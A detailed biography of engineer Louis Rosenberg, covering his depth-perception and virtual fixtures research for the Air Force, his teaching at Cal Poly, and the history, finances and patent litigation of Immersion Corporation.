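# Louis Rosenberg: career from Stanford and Air Force augmented reality research to Unanimous AI

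## Education, teaching posts and career in outline

Louis Barry Rosenberg (born 1969) is an American engineer, inventor and company founder. He is chief executive and chief scientist of Unanimous AI, which he started in 2014 and which makes software for large groups to make decisions together online. Before that he ran augmented reality experiments for the US Air Force, founded Immersion Corporation, whose devices let users feel what a computer shows them, and taught at a university in California. Unanimous AI's biography of him, *Louis Rosenberg, PhD*, credits him with more than 300 patents and five books. In recent years he has also written a good deal about the dangers of AI and immersive media.

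Virtual reality (VR) is a computer-generated environment that replaces what the user sees, hears or feels. Augmented reality (AR), which some sources call mixed reality, adds computer-generated content to the user's perception of a real place and keeps it aligned with that place. Haptic technology lets a user feel forces, surfaces or vibrations through a device, and "force feedback" is the kind that pushes back. Telepresence means working through a remote robot while seeing, and sometimes feeling, what happens there as if present. In an interview with Thomsen in *Force Feedback*, Rosenberg gave an example of combining AR and haptics, in which a surgeon touches a real scalpel to a virtual surface, feels the contact and slides the blade along it.

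### Stanford and NASA Ames

Rosenberg studied mechanical engineering at Stanford University, where he earned a BS in 1991, an MS in 1993 and a PhD in 1994, with Larry Leifer as his doctoral adviser. In his dissertation, *Virtual fixtures*, Rosenberg (1994) defended the claim in its subtitle that "perceptual overlays enhance operator performance in telepresence tasks". "Virtual fixture" is his term for sensory information laid over a workspace to guide a person's hand, as a ruler guides a pencil. He started Immersion in 1993, before finishing his doctorate. He also studied screenwriting at the University of California, Los Angeles.

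In *How a parachute accident helped jump-start augmented reality*, Rosenberg (2022) recalled that during his graduate research he developed the core ideas at Stanford, worked out some of the underlying technology at NASA's Ames Research Center and assembled the full system at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio. At Stanford he was based at the Center for Design Research, which built some of the early VR gloves, immersive vision systems and 3D audio systems. At Ames he worked part time in the Advanced Displays and Spatial Perception Laboratory on optimising depth perception in early 3D displays. His project page, *virtual fixtures 1991 1994*, also mentions tests at Ames of a workstation on which users could design their own fixtures for a task.

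A Silicon Graphics workstation then cost about $60,000, and the lag in the VR picture made people dizzy, including Rosenberg. By his account, he was bothered more by how enclosed and isolated VR made him feel. He wanted to bring virtual objects into real surroundings, which led him to the Air Force.

Between January and June 1992, Rosenberg tested how far apart the two viewpoints of a stereoscopic display need to be for depth perception. Such a display shows each eye a slightly different picture, and the brain merges the two into a scene with depth. Human eyes are about 6.3 cm apart on average, but a computer can draw the two pictures for any spacing, including zero, which gives both eyes the same flat view. Earlier studies disagreed about whether stereoscopic displays helped operators of remote machines at all. In *The Effect of Interocular Distance upon Depth Perception When Using Stereoscopic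 Displays*, Rosenberg (1992) treated the benefit as a matter of degree and varied the spacing from 0 to 8 cm.

There is a geometric reason to want a small spacing. The screen shows each point twice, once for each eye, and the horizontal gap between the two images is the parallax. For a viewer at distance d from the screen, a point at distance z from the viewer and an eye spacing e, similar triangles give:

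parallax = e × (z − d) / z

The gap is zero for a point on the surface of the screen, positive behind it and negative in front, and it grows in proportion to e. In the experiment, the screen was 80 cm away. For a point 20 cm behind it, the two images sit 1.26 cm apart at the natural spacing of 6.3 cm, and 0.6 cm apart at 3 cm. If the gap gets too large, the brain stops merging the images and the viewer sees double. The eyes also tire, because they must focus on the screen while the object appears to be somewhere else. So if a smaller spacing gave the same accuracy, designers could use it to increase depth range and comfort.

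Subjects wore liquid-crystal glasses that blocked each eye in turn, in step with a monitor that alternated the left and right pictures at 120 Hz. They saw two diamond-shaped pegs on a blue background. The computer placed one peg at random, and the subject moved the other with a mouse until it seemed to stand directly below. Nine people did 90 trials each with no time limit, and eight did 90 each with a limit of 2.5 seconds per trial. The spacing changed at random from trial to trial, and Rosenberg did not tell the subjects.

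Without stereo, the average depth error was about ten times the error at 6 cm, even though the pegs also had ordinary depth cues such as shading and change of size. But performance improved fastest in the first 2 cm, and Rosenberg could measure no further gain beyond 3 cm. The timed trials gave a curve of the same shape.

Sideways errors followed the same curve. He had not expected this, because lining up pegs from left to right does not obviously need depth vision. He attributed it to people judging depth along their line of sight, which runs at an angle away from the centre of a flat screen, so that part of a depth error becomes a sideways error. He checked this on the trials with a 1 cm spacing and found a mean sideways error of 0.026 cm near the centre of the screen and 0.14 cm near the edge.

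He advised designers to use a spacing of 2 to 3 cm instead of copying human anatomy. The data support this fairly well, and every subject's curve had a similar pattern, though his conclusions put the safe threshold at 3 cm, the top of that range. He also suggested that the results might apply to a wide range of depth tasks, but he had less evidence for this because both tests used the same two pegs. Nine subjects are also probably too few to rule out a small gain above 3 cm.

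The report's cover sheet lists Stanford's Center for Design Research as the performing organisation, the Air Force's Armstrong Laboratory as the sponsor and an Air Force graduate fellowship as part of the funding. It does not mention NASA. The subject matches the project Rosenberg remembers from NASA Ames, so this may be that work or a companion to it, but the evidence for his post there is his own account. According to his company's biography, he began his career at the Air Force Research Laboratory. However, he was a Stanford graduate student on a fellowship, and Armstrong Laboratory only later became part of that larger organisation.

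### Teaching and education research

Rosenberg turned to education about ten years after his doctorate. In June 2004, he presented his first paper in the field, which is linked to Santa Clara University, at a conference in Lugano. It described the design of a lesson using GPS technology. The lesson was constructivist, meaning that learners build an idea through their own activity instead of receiving it from a teacher. None of the later biographies discussed here lists a post at Santa Clara, so his connection to the university may have been loose.

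In 2005 Rosenberg joined California Polytechnic State University in San Luis Obispo (Cal Poly) as an assistant professor of mechanical engineering. He later moved to education, where he was professor of educational technology and held the Cotchett endowed chair. He taught engineering, design, educational technology and entrepreneurship, according to *Louis Rosenberg*, a 2023 biography from the Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator (GESDA).

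Much of his research at Cal Poly concerned using video to help people review their own work. In April 2006 he presented time-lapse video, which compresses hours of a group's activity into minutes, to engineering educators as a tool for self-reflection in collaborative design. In 2007 he and J. Gentilucci presented a paper on using first-person video, shot from the point of view of the person doing the task, to support teacher education. In spring 2008 he and G. J. Petersen wrote about time-lapse video for collaborative learning projects in general, in a journal for educational leaders. This shift in audience from engineers to educators fits his change of field. His own selected list of publications has nothing more until 2015, when his papers on group intelligence begin.

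In *Dyslexia To Design*, a profile for *Cal Poly Magazine*, Ketchum (2007) asked how Rosenberg's dyslexia bears on this work. Rosenberg got his first computer in 1980 and began writing programs. When he misspelled something, he got a syntax error and could try again, which he found helpful as a dyslexic. He described his career as a study of human perception, with his own dyslexia as a source of insight. This is his own interpretation, published in his employer's magazine, but it fits the projects. The depth study, the virtual fixtures and the classroom videos all change what a person perceives in order to help with a task.

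The rank he reached is less clear. Crowdsourcing Week's *Dr. Louis Rosenberg* describes him as a former "tenured professor" at California State University, the system that includes Cal Poly. GESDA and the Family Online Safety Institute's *Dr. Louis Rosenberg* use only the word "professor", and Unanimous AI does not mention the post. Assistant professors in the United States do not normally have tenure, which is usually decided after about six years. A donor-funded endowed chair often goes to a tenured professor but does not prove tenure. The claim that he had tenure is therefore plausible but unconfirmed.

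None of these biographies gives the year he left, either. He had left by 2023, when GESDA described the post in the past tense. He may have left when he founded Unanimous AI in 2014, but that is a guess.

### Career by date

Documents of the time support most of the dates up to 2000. TWST's *Louis Rosenberg* (2000), an interview from March of that year, introduces him as Immersion's chairman, president and chief executive since May 1993. Immersion Corporation's *Prospectus* (1999) is a draft prospectus for its initial public offering, and he signed the company's 2000 letter to shareholders as chairman. However, The Daily Universe's *FEELit mouse is tactile tool*, a student newspaper article, dates Immersion's founding to 1992 and credits three Stanford graduate students.

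The dates for the smaller companies come mainly from Rosenberg or his company. Several organisations repeat them, but GESDA and Unanimous AI share long stretches of wording, and FOSI and Crowdsourcing Week open their accounts of his work with nearly the same sentence. All four texts probably draw on material from Rosenberg or his company, so they count as roughly one source.

| Year | Event | Main evidence |
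| --- | --- | --- |
| 1991 | Receives his BS from Stanford; proposes the Virtual Fixtures project to the Air Force | Stanford alumni page; recollections of Rosenberg |
| 1992 | Studies depth perception; builds and tests the Virtual Fixtures system | Air Force report by Rosenberg; recollections of Rosenberg |
| 1993 | Receives his MS from Stanford; founds Immersion Corporation | Stanford alumni page; TWST |
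| 1994 | Receives his PhD from Stanford | Thesis by Rosenberg |
| 1996 | Founds Microscribe, a maker of 3D digitisers | Unanimous AI |
| 1999 | Takes Immersion public on Nasdaq | Immersion Corporation; Unanimous AI |
| 2000 | Gives up the post of chief executive at Immersion | Immersion's later filings |
| 2004 | Founds Outland Research (2002 in some accounts); presents the GPS lesson | Unanimous AI; his publication list |
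| 2005 | Joins Cal Poly | Ketchum, for his being there by 2007 |
| 2006–2008 | Publishes on time-lapse and first-person video in teaching | His publication list |
| 2011 | Sells Outland Research to Google | Unanimous AI |
| 2014 | Founds Unanimous AI | Unanimous AI; GESDA |
| 2023 | Introduces Hyperchat AI, a system for conversation in large groups | Unanimous AI |
| 2024 | Publishes *Our Next Reality* with Alvin Wang Graylin | Unanimous AI, for the book and year |
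| 2026 | Leads Unanimous AI; receives further US patents | Unanimous AI; his patent list |

### Present roles

As of late 2026, Rosenberg's only clearly current post is at Unanimous AI. According to the company's biography, he started out "34 years ago", which dates the text to 2025 or 2026 if the count runs from 1991 or 1992. His patents include US grants in May and June 2026 for systems in which AI mediates conversations among large groups.

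Older biographies also list advisory work, much of it on the metaverse, meaning shared virtual worlds that people enter through VR or AR. In 2023 GESDA listed him as volunteer chief scientist of the Responsible Metaverse Alliance, volunteer global technology adviser to the XR Safety Initiative (XR, or extended reality, covers both VR and AR), and a member of the Future of Marketing Institute's advisory board. FOSI lists the first two posts as current, but on an undated page, and Unanimous AI mentions none of the three. The last firm date for all three is therefore 2023, and he may have given them up since.

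## The Virtual Fixtures experiments at Armstrong Laboratory, 1991–1994

Rosenberg built and tested his virtual fixtures at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base with a telepresence research group at the Air Force's Armstrong Laboratory. He wrote up the early experiments in detail at the time, and those reports differ in places from his later descriptions.

### The ruler and the pitch

In *The Use of Virtual Fixtures as Perceptual Overlays to Enhance Operator Performance*, Rosenberg (1992) proposed that a computer could help someone operating a remote robot the way a ruler helps someone draw a straight line. People drawing freehand have to watch the pencil constantly and keep correcting it. With a ruler, they draw faster and straighter and can look elsewhere. When they cut with a knife, the ruler also protects the work if the blade slips.

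Most telepresence researchers were trying to make the link between operator and robot so faithful that the operator would forget it. Rosenberg wanted to add virtual objects that did not exist where the robot was. A virtual ruler has no mass, can pass through solid objects and disappears at the touch of a button. In his main example, a surgeon operating by remote control sees a virtual sheet of glass passing through the patient's body. A groove in the glass guides the scalpel, and the glass stops it from cutting too deep.

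In his 2022 article, Rosenberg recalled pitching the idea in 1991 to the laboratory's Human Sensory Feedback Group, with uses ranging from manufacturing to surgery and satellite repair. The Air Force agreed to cover his expenses at Stanford, gave him a small equipment budget and let him use its hardware. He estimated that by the end the system used nearly a million dollars' worth of hardware.

The group already had much of what Rosenberg needed. In *Air Force Research in Human Sensory Feedback for Telepresence*, Julian, a captain at the laboratory, traced the Air Force's renewed interest in remote manipulators to 1985. He described tests in which people put pegs into a board with and without an exoskeleton, a frame worn on the upper body that tracks the arms. The exoskeleton alone cut their performance by 32 to 41%. Julian did not mention Rosenberg, whose contribution seems to have been the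 overlays more than the apparatus.

Rosenberg could not afford video cameras. By his account, engineers from a parachute project at the base told him in the summer of 1992 that a parachute had failed to open and a dummy rig carrying instruments had crashed. He asked to see the wreckage and built two working cameras from the six on board. His account is the only evidence for this story, but the date fits, since he ran the first reported tests in June and July 1992. Those tests used one camera. The other may have been a spare or been used in a later version.

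### How the 1992 system worked

The subject wore an exoskeleton that measured the position of the right hand but could not apply force to it. A computer sent the hand's position to an industrial robot arm on the far side of the laboratory, behind the subject, and the arm moved a peg between holes in a board. The task was hard to do remotely, so Rosenberg programmed the robot to keep the peg at right angles to the board and to move only in a horizontal plane level with the holes.

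A single camera filmed the board. The subject looked through magnifying binocular optics at a distant monitor, which made the board appear within arm's reach. The robot's gripper appeared where the subject felt his own hand to be.

For the fixtures, Rosenberg mounted sheets of acrylic on a wooden platform in front of the subject, where the board seemed to stand. The subject could not see the sheets, but when the handle of the exoskeleton touched one, the subject felt a hard surface that seemed to belong to the remote board. A PC also played tones through headphones in response to the hand's position.

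The "virtual" surfaces were therefore real pieces of plastic, and only the tones were computer-generated. Rosenberg explained that he did not want the limits of force-feedback hardware to affect a first test of the idea. The choice was reasonable, but it means the 1992 results show what a perfect surface could do, which a computer could not yet produce.

### Measuring performance with Fitts's law

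The psychologist Paul Fitts proposed in 1954 that the time for an aimed movement depends on how much information the nervous system must process to make it. The difficulty of a movement, in bits, is:

difficulty = log₂(2A / W)

Here A is the distance moved and W is the tolerance, which for a peg is the hole's diameter minus the peg's. Under Fitts's law, movement time rises linearly with difficulty. Rosenberg's main measure of performance was difficulty divided by time, in bits per second.

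In the hardest task, subjects moved a 1.50 cm peg 16 cm to a 2.00 cm hole. The tolerance is 0.5 cm, so the difficulty is log₂(2 × 16 / 0.5) = 6 bits. Six subjects took 2,058 milliseconds (ms) on average without a fixture, or 2.92 bits per second. With Fixture 8, the most effective, they took 1,270 ms, or 4.72 bits per second, a gain of 62%. Averaged over all six levels of difficulty, the gain was 70%, the headline result.

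Rosenberg tested eight fixtures on eight subjects over nine daily sessions, the first two for practice. In each test a subject did 36 timed insertions. Only six subjects contributed to the results for Fixtures 5, 7 and 8.

| Fixture | What subjects felt or heard | Day | Mean time without and with it (ms) | Reduction in time | Gain in bits per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Horizontal surface level with the holes | 3 and most later days | 1,622; 1,344 | 17% | 21% |
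| 2 | Fixture 1 plus a wall that limits how far back the hand can go | 4 | 1,622; 1,225 | 24% | 34% |
| 3 | Fixture 1 plus a slanted wall that funnels the hand towards the hole | 4 | 1,622; 1,049 | 35% | 59% |
| 4 | Fixture 3 plus a stop in front of the hole | 5 | 1,622; 1,102 | 32% | 53% |
| 5 | Surface for the idle left hand to rest on | 6 | 1,272; 1,078 | 15% | 20% |
| 6 | Fixture 3 plus a small funnel into the hole | 7 | 1,622; 1,068 | 34% | 57% |
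| 7 | Fixture 1 plus tones that rise from left to right | 9 | 1,541; 1,023 | 34% | 52% |
| 8 | Fixture 6 plus a tone that rises in pitch just in front of the hole | 8 | 1,541; 915 | 41% | 70% |

The table gives ordinary percentage reductions, calculated from the mean times. Rosenberg's own percentages are larger because he divided each difference by the average of the two times instead of by the original time. For Fixture 8, he listed a 52.5% "decrease in movement time", but the ordinary reduction, from 1,541 to 915 ms, is about 41%. The 70% figure is not inflated in this way, since people who need 41% less time work at about 1.7 times the rate.

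Fixture 1 only stopped the hand from moving up and down, which the robot's software already ignored, but subjects still got faster. Rosenberg concluded that they had been wasting effort on a direction that did not matter. Fixture 5 never touched the working hand. Rosenberg had noticed that people who did the task in person rested their free hand on the board, and he attributed the fixture's effect to a better sense of where the board was. Most subjects who used Fixture 7, which played tones, did not realise that they had sped up.

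### How much of the gain was practice?

Subjects did the unaided trials on day 3 and Fixture 8 on day 8, so anything they learned in between would count as an effect of the fixture. Rosenberg repeated Fixture 1 on nearly every test day so that he could track this learning and compensate for it. However, he published neither the daily times for Fixture 1 nor a corrected result, and his percentages follow directly from the uncorrected times.

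Rosenberg's tables suggest how large the effect of practice may have been. Without a fixture, six subjects averaged 1,541 ms in the comparison for Fixtures 7 and 8, and six subjects averaged 1,272 ms in the comparison for Fixture 5, apparently on day 6. If these were the same people, their average unaided time had fallen by 17%. Measured against 1,272 ms, Fixture 8 saved 28% of the time instead of 41%, and the gain in bits per second was about 40% instead of 70%.

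Practice probably does not explain all of the improvement. Subjects used Fixture 5 on the same day as its unaided comparison and were 15% faster with it. They also tried Fixtures 2 and 3 on the same day, and the slanted wall cut the time by another 14%. Rosenberg cited the consistent times as a sign that the results were reliable, but consistency within one day does not rule out learning between days. The fixtures very likely helped, but 70% is best treated as an upper limit on their effect.

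Rosenberg also hoped that fixtures would take people beyond their natural abilities, but this experiment could not test that because every subject wore the exoskeleton and he did not compare them with people using their bare hands. Julian reported losses from an exoskeleton alone, so the fixtures may only have restored some of what subjects lost by wearing one.

### Time delay

Signals to and from a distant robot take time, so the operator sees each movement late. A 250 ms delay corresponds to a round trip to a robot about 37,000 km away, roughly the distance of a satellite in geostationary orbit. Operators cope by moving a little and then waiting to see the result. A virtual fixture is on the operator's side of the link, so the operator can feel it immediately whatever the delay.

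In *The Use of Virtual Fixtures to Enhance Operator Performance* (1993), Rosenberg tested this on six subjects with the same acrylic sheets. This time he randomised the order of the four test days for each subject, which guards better against practice effects. The table gives mean times and the average increase due to the delay.

| Fixture | No delay | 250 ms delay | 450 ms delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
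| None | 1,272 ms | 1,731 ms (+36%) | 1,842 ms (+44%) |
| 5 (surface for the left hand) | 1,077 ms | 1,344 ms (+25%) | 1,543 ms (+43%) |
| 4 (funnel and stop) | 1,083 ms | 1,187 ms (+10%) | 1,100 ms (+2%) |
| 6 (two funnels) | 1,039 ms | 1,082 ms (+4%) | 1,058 ms (+2%) |

With Fixture 6, neither increase was statistically significant. Subjects said they could rely on what they felt and no longer had to wait for the picture. Recordings of their hand movements were consistent with this. Without a fixture, the hand paused in front of the hole, several times at 450 ms, but these pauses disappeared with Fixture 6.

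This is stronger evidence than the 70% figure, because the effect is large and each subject worked under all three delays with a given fixture on the same day. But the two studies are not independent. The no-delay times for no fixture, Fixture 5 and Fixture 6 match those of six subjects in the 1992 report at every level of difficulty, so Rosenberg must have used some of the same data twice. The no-delay column also supports the suspicion about practice, since Fixture 6 cuts the time by only 18% there, about half the reduction in the 1992 comparison.

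Rosenberg argued that fixtures had an advantage over predictive displays, which let the operator work on a simulation of the remote site and so need an accurate model of it. Fixtures require less information about the site, but in an unfamiliar place someone would still have to find the target first and put the fixture there. In his experiments the target was already known, since every trial ended at the same hole, and he had shaped Fixtures 4 and 6 around it. He proposed a workstation on which operators could build their own fixtures from simple parts.

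### From acrylic to computed surfaces

To replace the acrylic, Rosenberg needed a machine that could imitate a hard surface, but virtual walls of the time felt "mushy" or "sticky". Engineers usually simulated a wall as a very stiff spring, but motors could not make the spring stiff enough. Rosenberg looked for a way round this in *Perceptual Design of a Virtual Rigid Surface Contact* (1993), using facilities at NASA Ames. He compared the problem to drawing, where a good sketch leaves out most of what a photograph contains but people still recognise the object.

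Rosenberg broke the feel of a wall into the first contact, the hardness when pressed, and the release. Seven subjects pushed a motorised joystick against various virtual walls and rated each wall on these qualities and on how wall-like it felt overall. Combinations of simple forces, such as springs and dampers, produced convincing walls without the very high stiffness that a physical model would require.

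In a 1994 study, Rosenberg tested computer-generated haptic overlays, which as much as doubled performance. He probably used the exoskeleton that Burke, Bartholet and Nelson described in *Exoskeleton Master Controller with Force-Reflecting Telepresence* while it was still being developed for the laboratory. Its motors pulled on cables to push against the wearer's arm. *Kinesthetic Force/Moment Feedback via Active Exoskeleton* (Williams, Murphy and colleagues, 1998) describes it in use at Wright-Patterson with a robot arm of the same make as the one in the 1992 tests.

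Rosenberg's 2022 article seems to merge these versions. He described an exoskeleton full of motors and gears that pushed back, surfaces that attracted the peg like magnets, and a virtual liquid as thick as honey. None of this was possible with the passive exoskeleton and acrylic sheets of 1992, which he had lubricated to remove friction. The article's gains of more than 100% also fit the 1994 study better than the 70% of 1992, but the sounds it describes fit the first system.

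The article opens with a virtual cone that appears over the target hole. In 1992 subjects saw no fixtures, and Rosenberg listed visible ones as future work. The time-delay study used only touch, and *Virtual fixtures as tools to enhance operator performance in telepresence environments* (Rosenberg, 1993) again dealt with touch and sound. If subjects saw cones, it was in a later prototype. The versions are easy to confuse because a caption in the article dates a photograph of the system to 1992.

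### Was it the first augmented reality system?

Rosenberg wrote in 2022 that VR experts regard his platform as the first interactive AR system that let people engage with real and virtual objects together. VR & AR Wiki's *Virtual fixture* makes much the same claim, relying partly on his own websites.

AR itself is much older. In the 1960s, according to the trade publication Architosh (2021), Ivan Sutherland and his student Bob Sproull built the Sword of Damocles, a head-mounted display whose simple wire-frame shapes moved as the wearer's head moved. Half-silvered mirrors let the wearer see the room behind the shapes. SRI's *Realer than real* also dates AR's first appearance to the 1960s. In his article, Rosenberg credits Sutherland with head-mounted displays and head tracking, but treats them as the origins of VR.

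Rosenberg has also said that he did the project before anyone had coined the phrase "augmented reality", but the phrase predates his experiments. Boeing researchers Thomas Caudell and David Mizell used it in the title of a paper in January 1992, five months before his first reported tests. They proposed a see-through headset to guide aircraft assembly workers. Rosenberg pitched his project to the Air Force before their paper appeared, and he may not have known of their work.

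Steven Feiner's group at Columbia University published its best-known early system in 1993, a tracked headset that drew instructions over a real laser printer. Rosenberg's tests were earlier but had no computer graphics. Ronald Azuma claims to have built "the first AR system that worked" for his dissertation at the University of North Carolina, meaning that virtual and real objects stayed aligned while the viewer moved around. Rosenberg's subjects looked into fixed eyepieces at the picture from a fixed camera, so his 1992 system did not have to maintain alignment for a moving viewer.

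Rosenberg may well have built the first AR system that people could feel, and this is his strongest claim to priority. By 1994, people could move a real peg against computed surfaces that lined up with a real board, which none of these rivals offered. The claim is weaker for 1992, because the surfaces were plastic and the computer generated only the tones.

The wiki also repeats the claim that he was the first to show by experiment that immersive AR improves performance. His own 1992 report cites earlier research in which visual overlays helped people operate remote machines. A safer claim is that he extended that result to overlays that people feel and hear.

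### Later use in robotics and surgery

Robotics researchers adopted the term and the idea. In *Haptic Virtual Fixtures for Robot-Assisted Manipulation*, Abbott, Marayong and Okamura distinguish guidance fixtures, which help keep a robot on a desired path, from forbidden-region fixtures, which keep it out of certain areas. They class Rosenberg's surfaces as forbidden-region fixtures, although he thought of several of them as guides. A funnel fits both categories because it guides the hand by blocking movement in the wrong directions.

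Software now creates the barriers that were once made of acrylic. In a typical system, a computer tracks the operator's hand, and motors push the hand back when it crosses a virtual boundary. The farther the hand goes past the boundary, the harder the motors push. Engineers can make the boundary rigid or let the operator push through it a little.

In *On Application of Virtual Fixtures as an Aid for Telemanipulation and Training*, Payandeh and Stanisic used fixtures to give operators visual and force cues and to restrict the robot's motion. In a preliminary study, they found that the fixtures helped. By 2005, engineers had also built a remote manipulation system that let the operator create and adjust virtual surfaces from a screen, much like the workstation Rosenberg had proposed.

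Surgical researchers use guidance fixtures to keep an instrument on a planned line, and forbidden regions to protect tissue or stop a robot's instruments from colliding. This resembles the grooved sheet of glass in the 1992 report. Rosenberg says that most robot-assisted surgery systems now use virtual fixtures. Laboratory studies show that surgical researchers have adopted the idea, but not how many hospital systems use it, so his claim is unconfirmed.

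## Immersion Corporation, Outland Research and the patents

Rosenberg founded Immersion in 1993, while the virtual fixtures experiments were still under way. The 1992 system had used sheets of acrylic, and Immersion tried to build a business around surfaces produced by a computer. Immersion's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (1999) dates its incorporation to May 1993 and names Rosenberg and Timothy Lacey, who had also studied mechanical engineering at Stanford, as founders. The student newspaper that credited three graduate students with founding the company may have counted Bruce Schena as the third. Schena, another Stanford-trained engineer, became chief technology officer in January 1995.

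### How a force-feedback joystick or mouse works

An ordinary joystick or mouse only sends information to the computer. In a force-feedback device, sensors measure where the user has moved the handle, a processor works out what force the object on the screen would exert there, and motors apply that force to the hand. The device repeats this cycle many times a second.

The simplest case is the usual spring model of a wall:

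force = stiffness × distance past the surface

The force is zero until the handle reaches the wall. If the stiffness is 2 newtons per millimetre, a handle 1 mm past the surface meets 2 newtons of resistance, and one 3 mm past it meets 6. To simulate a thick liquid, the processor makes the force depend on speed instead of position, so the handle meets more resistance the faster it moves. To simulate a groove, the motors push the handle towards the centre line from either side.

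If the force arrives late, the handle has already moved, and a virtual wall feels soft or starts to shake. Immersion therefore put a dedicated processor inside the joystick or mouse. The game sent it a short command such as "wall" or "liquid" with a few settings, and the device did the fast calculations. Programmers could choose a sensation by name without working out the mathematics. This approach resembles that of Rosenberg's 1993 study of virtual walls.

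### Simulators, games and the FEELit mouse

Immersion began developing medical products in its first year. Its July 1995 product list, *Immersion Corporation* (1995), includes a needle insertion simulator, a virtual catheter and the Virtual Laparoscopic Interface. Laparoscopic surgery suits simulation because the surgeon works through small cuts with long instruments and watches a screen. In a simulator, the trainee holds instrument handles while software draws the inside of the body and motors supply the resistance of the tissue.

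By 1999 Immersion also made a trainer for sinus surgery and licensed its technology to HT Medical Systems, whose simulators let trainees feel events such as a catheter hitting an unexpected obstruction in an artery. Immersion bought HT Medical in 2000.

Immersion licensed its technology for games under the name I-FORCE, and the first I-FORCE joystick came out in 1996. Force-feedback models made up about 3% of the joysticks sold for PCs in the United States in 1997 and 6% in 1998. By June 1999 they accounted for 10% of unit sales but more than 25% of the money spent, according to *Immersion Corp. Makes a Strong Debut*.

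In 1997 Immersion introduced FEELit, which brought the same idea to the mouse. Links on a web page pulled the cursor towards them, the edge of a window felt like a groove, and a folder grew heavier as the user filled it. These effects worked like small virtual fixtures for the desktop. Logitech licensed FEELit in April 1998 and released the first FEELit mouse, the Wingman Force Feedback Mouse, in 1999.

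Immersion risked losing money on the mouse. According to Immersion's *Proxy Statement* (2001), Logitech owed it 5% of the revenue from these mice. In turn, Immersion agreed to reimburse up to $200,000 a quarter of Logitech's marketing costs for five quarters from the start of 2000. If Logitech claimed the full amount, it would have had to sell $4 million worth of mice a quarter for the royalties to cover the subsidy. Immersion's total revenue from Logitech in 2000, including joysticks and consulting, was about $1.3 million, so mouse sales probably fell far short of that. In March 2000 the two companies extended the licence to a cheaper kind of tactile mouse, which suggests that price was part of the problem.

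### MicroScribe

According to the filings, the MicroScribe-3D was an Immersion product, although Rosenberg's company biography lists MicroScribe as a separate company that he founded in 1996. The device was a jointed arm with a stylus. A user traced the outline of a physical object, and the computer built a three-dimensional model from the positions of the tip. Immersion developed its first such digitiser in 1994, and the MicroScribe-3D appears on the 1995 product list.

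In July 1997, Immersion formed MicroScribe LLC, a company that made no products. Immersion transferred its digitiser patents to the new company and took back an exclusive licence to use them. It then gave nearly all the economic interest in MicroScribe LLC to its shareholders at the time, including 25.9% to Rosenberg. Immersion continued to make and sell the digitisers and paid MicroScribe LLC a royalty of 5 to 10% of net receipts.

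Immersion's royalty expense was only $117,000 in 2000, and Rosenberg's share of what MicroScribe LLC paid out that year was roughly $24,000. He had a real part in the LLC as one of its managers and its largest known owner. But "founded in 1996" is wrong for both the product and the patent company, since the product existed before then and the company was formed later.

### Finances and the stock market listing

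The MicroScribe-3D digitiser mattered more to Immersion than the company's reputation for force feedback would suggest. Product sales brought in about three quarters of revenue in 1998, with the MicroScribe-3D among the main sources of growth, while royalties brought in only 6%.

| Period | Revenue | Product sales | Royalties | Net loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1994 | $561,000 | $444,000 | none | $5,000 |
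| 1995 | $1,353,000 | $1,068,000 | none | $57,000 |
| 1996 | $2,737,000 | $2,022,000 | none | $81,000 |
| 1997 | $4,332,000 | $2,908,000 | $14,000 | $527,000 |
| 1998 | $5,021,000 | $3,725,000 | $321,000 | $1,673,000 |
| First half of 1999 | $3,503,000 | $2,133,000 | $622,000 | $2,118,000 |

A single $1.19 million charge, for unfinished technology bought from Cybernet Systems, made up more than half of Immersion's loss in the first half of 1999. Even without that charge, the company was losing more each year as it grew. Immersion planned to earn most of its revenue from royalties, and it warned investors that its past results were of little use in judging that plan.

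Intel and Logitech had already invested. In April 1998 they bought a combined $5.75 million of new shares, with Logitech buying most of them. The next month Immersion bought back shares from existing holders at $3.66 each, including 257,838 from Rosenberg for about $943,000. In August 1999 he was still the largest shareholder with 20.9%, counting options he could exercise. Cybernet had 13.6%, Logitech 10.8% and Lacey 9.6%.

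Immersion went public on 12 November 1999 at $12 a share and closed its first day at $18.625, up 55%. The share-price index in the 2001 proxy statement implies a price of about $60 at the end of March 2000, near the top of the technology boom. By the end of that year, the price had fallen to $7.52. The Nasdaq index also fell, but by much less.

Rosenberg stepped down as president and chief executive in October 2000, when the board hired Robert O'Malley, a former IBM manager, after what it called an extensive search. The proxy statement gives no reason. Rosenberg stayed on as chairman and held 12.0% of the company in March 2001. In October 2000, he and the company also agreed to cancel an option on 500,000 shares that he had received in February. Its exercise price of $34.75 was by then higher than the share price.

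### The suits against Microsoft and Sony

Immersion's licensing business depended on its patents. In *IPO Pipeline*, the journalist Hal Plotkin quoted a Logitech marketing director as saying that the patents left "really no alternative to Immersion". But the company did not claim to have invented force feedback, and its prospectus acknowledged "a substantial history of prior art", meaning earlier work by others.

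Microsoft had already paid a fixed sum for a licence to use Immersion's patents in joysticks and steering wheels for PCs, and in August 1999 the two companies announced that they would work together on force feedback for games. But the licence did not cover game consoles. In February 2002, after talks failed, Immersion sued Microsoft and Sony over the vibrating controllers of the Xbox and PlayStation, as the law firm Pinsent Masons reported at the time.

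These controllers use a simpler technology than Rosenberg's joysticks. Exparte's *Immersion Corp v. Sony Computer Entertainment America Inc*, a summary of the complaint, breaks down claim 1 of one of the patents, number 6,275,213. A patent claim lists the parts that a product must have to infringe. This one covers a system with:

- something that produces a changing signal about the state of a game or sensor
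- a motor that spins an off-centre weight, which makes the device shake
- a processor that interprets the signal and drives the motor so that the speed and strength of the vibration vary

When a car in a game hits a barrier, the game reports the crash, the processor turns the report into a command for the motor, and the player feels a jolt. Unlike a force-feedback joystick, the system does not need to track the position of the player's hand and cannot push it in a chosen direction. Exparte points to the word "interpreting" as a likely weak spot, because a defendant could argue that its controller only passes on instructions from the console.

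Rosenberg did not invent this system. Tremblay and Yim are the inventors on patent 6,275,213, *Tactile feedback man-machine interface device*, and on the earlier patent from which it descends. The other patent in the jury's verdict, number 6,424,333, belongs to the same family, and the US patent office's *OG Notices* (2005) lists Mark Tremblay as its first inventor. Immersion acquired the family when it bought Virtual Technologies in September 2000, a month before Rosenberg handed over to O'Malley.

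He can therefore take some credit for the purchase, but not for the invention. Immersion's 1999 prospectus had listed simple vibration, "sometimes referred to as 'dual shock'", among the technologies its licensees had to compete with. Immersion later sued over Sony's DualShock controller.

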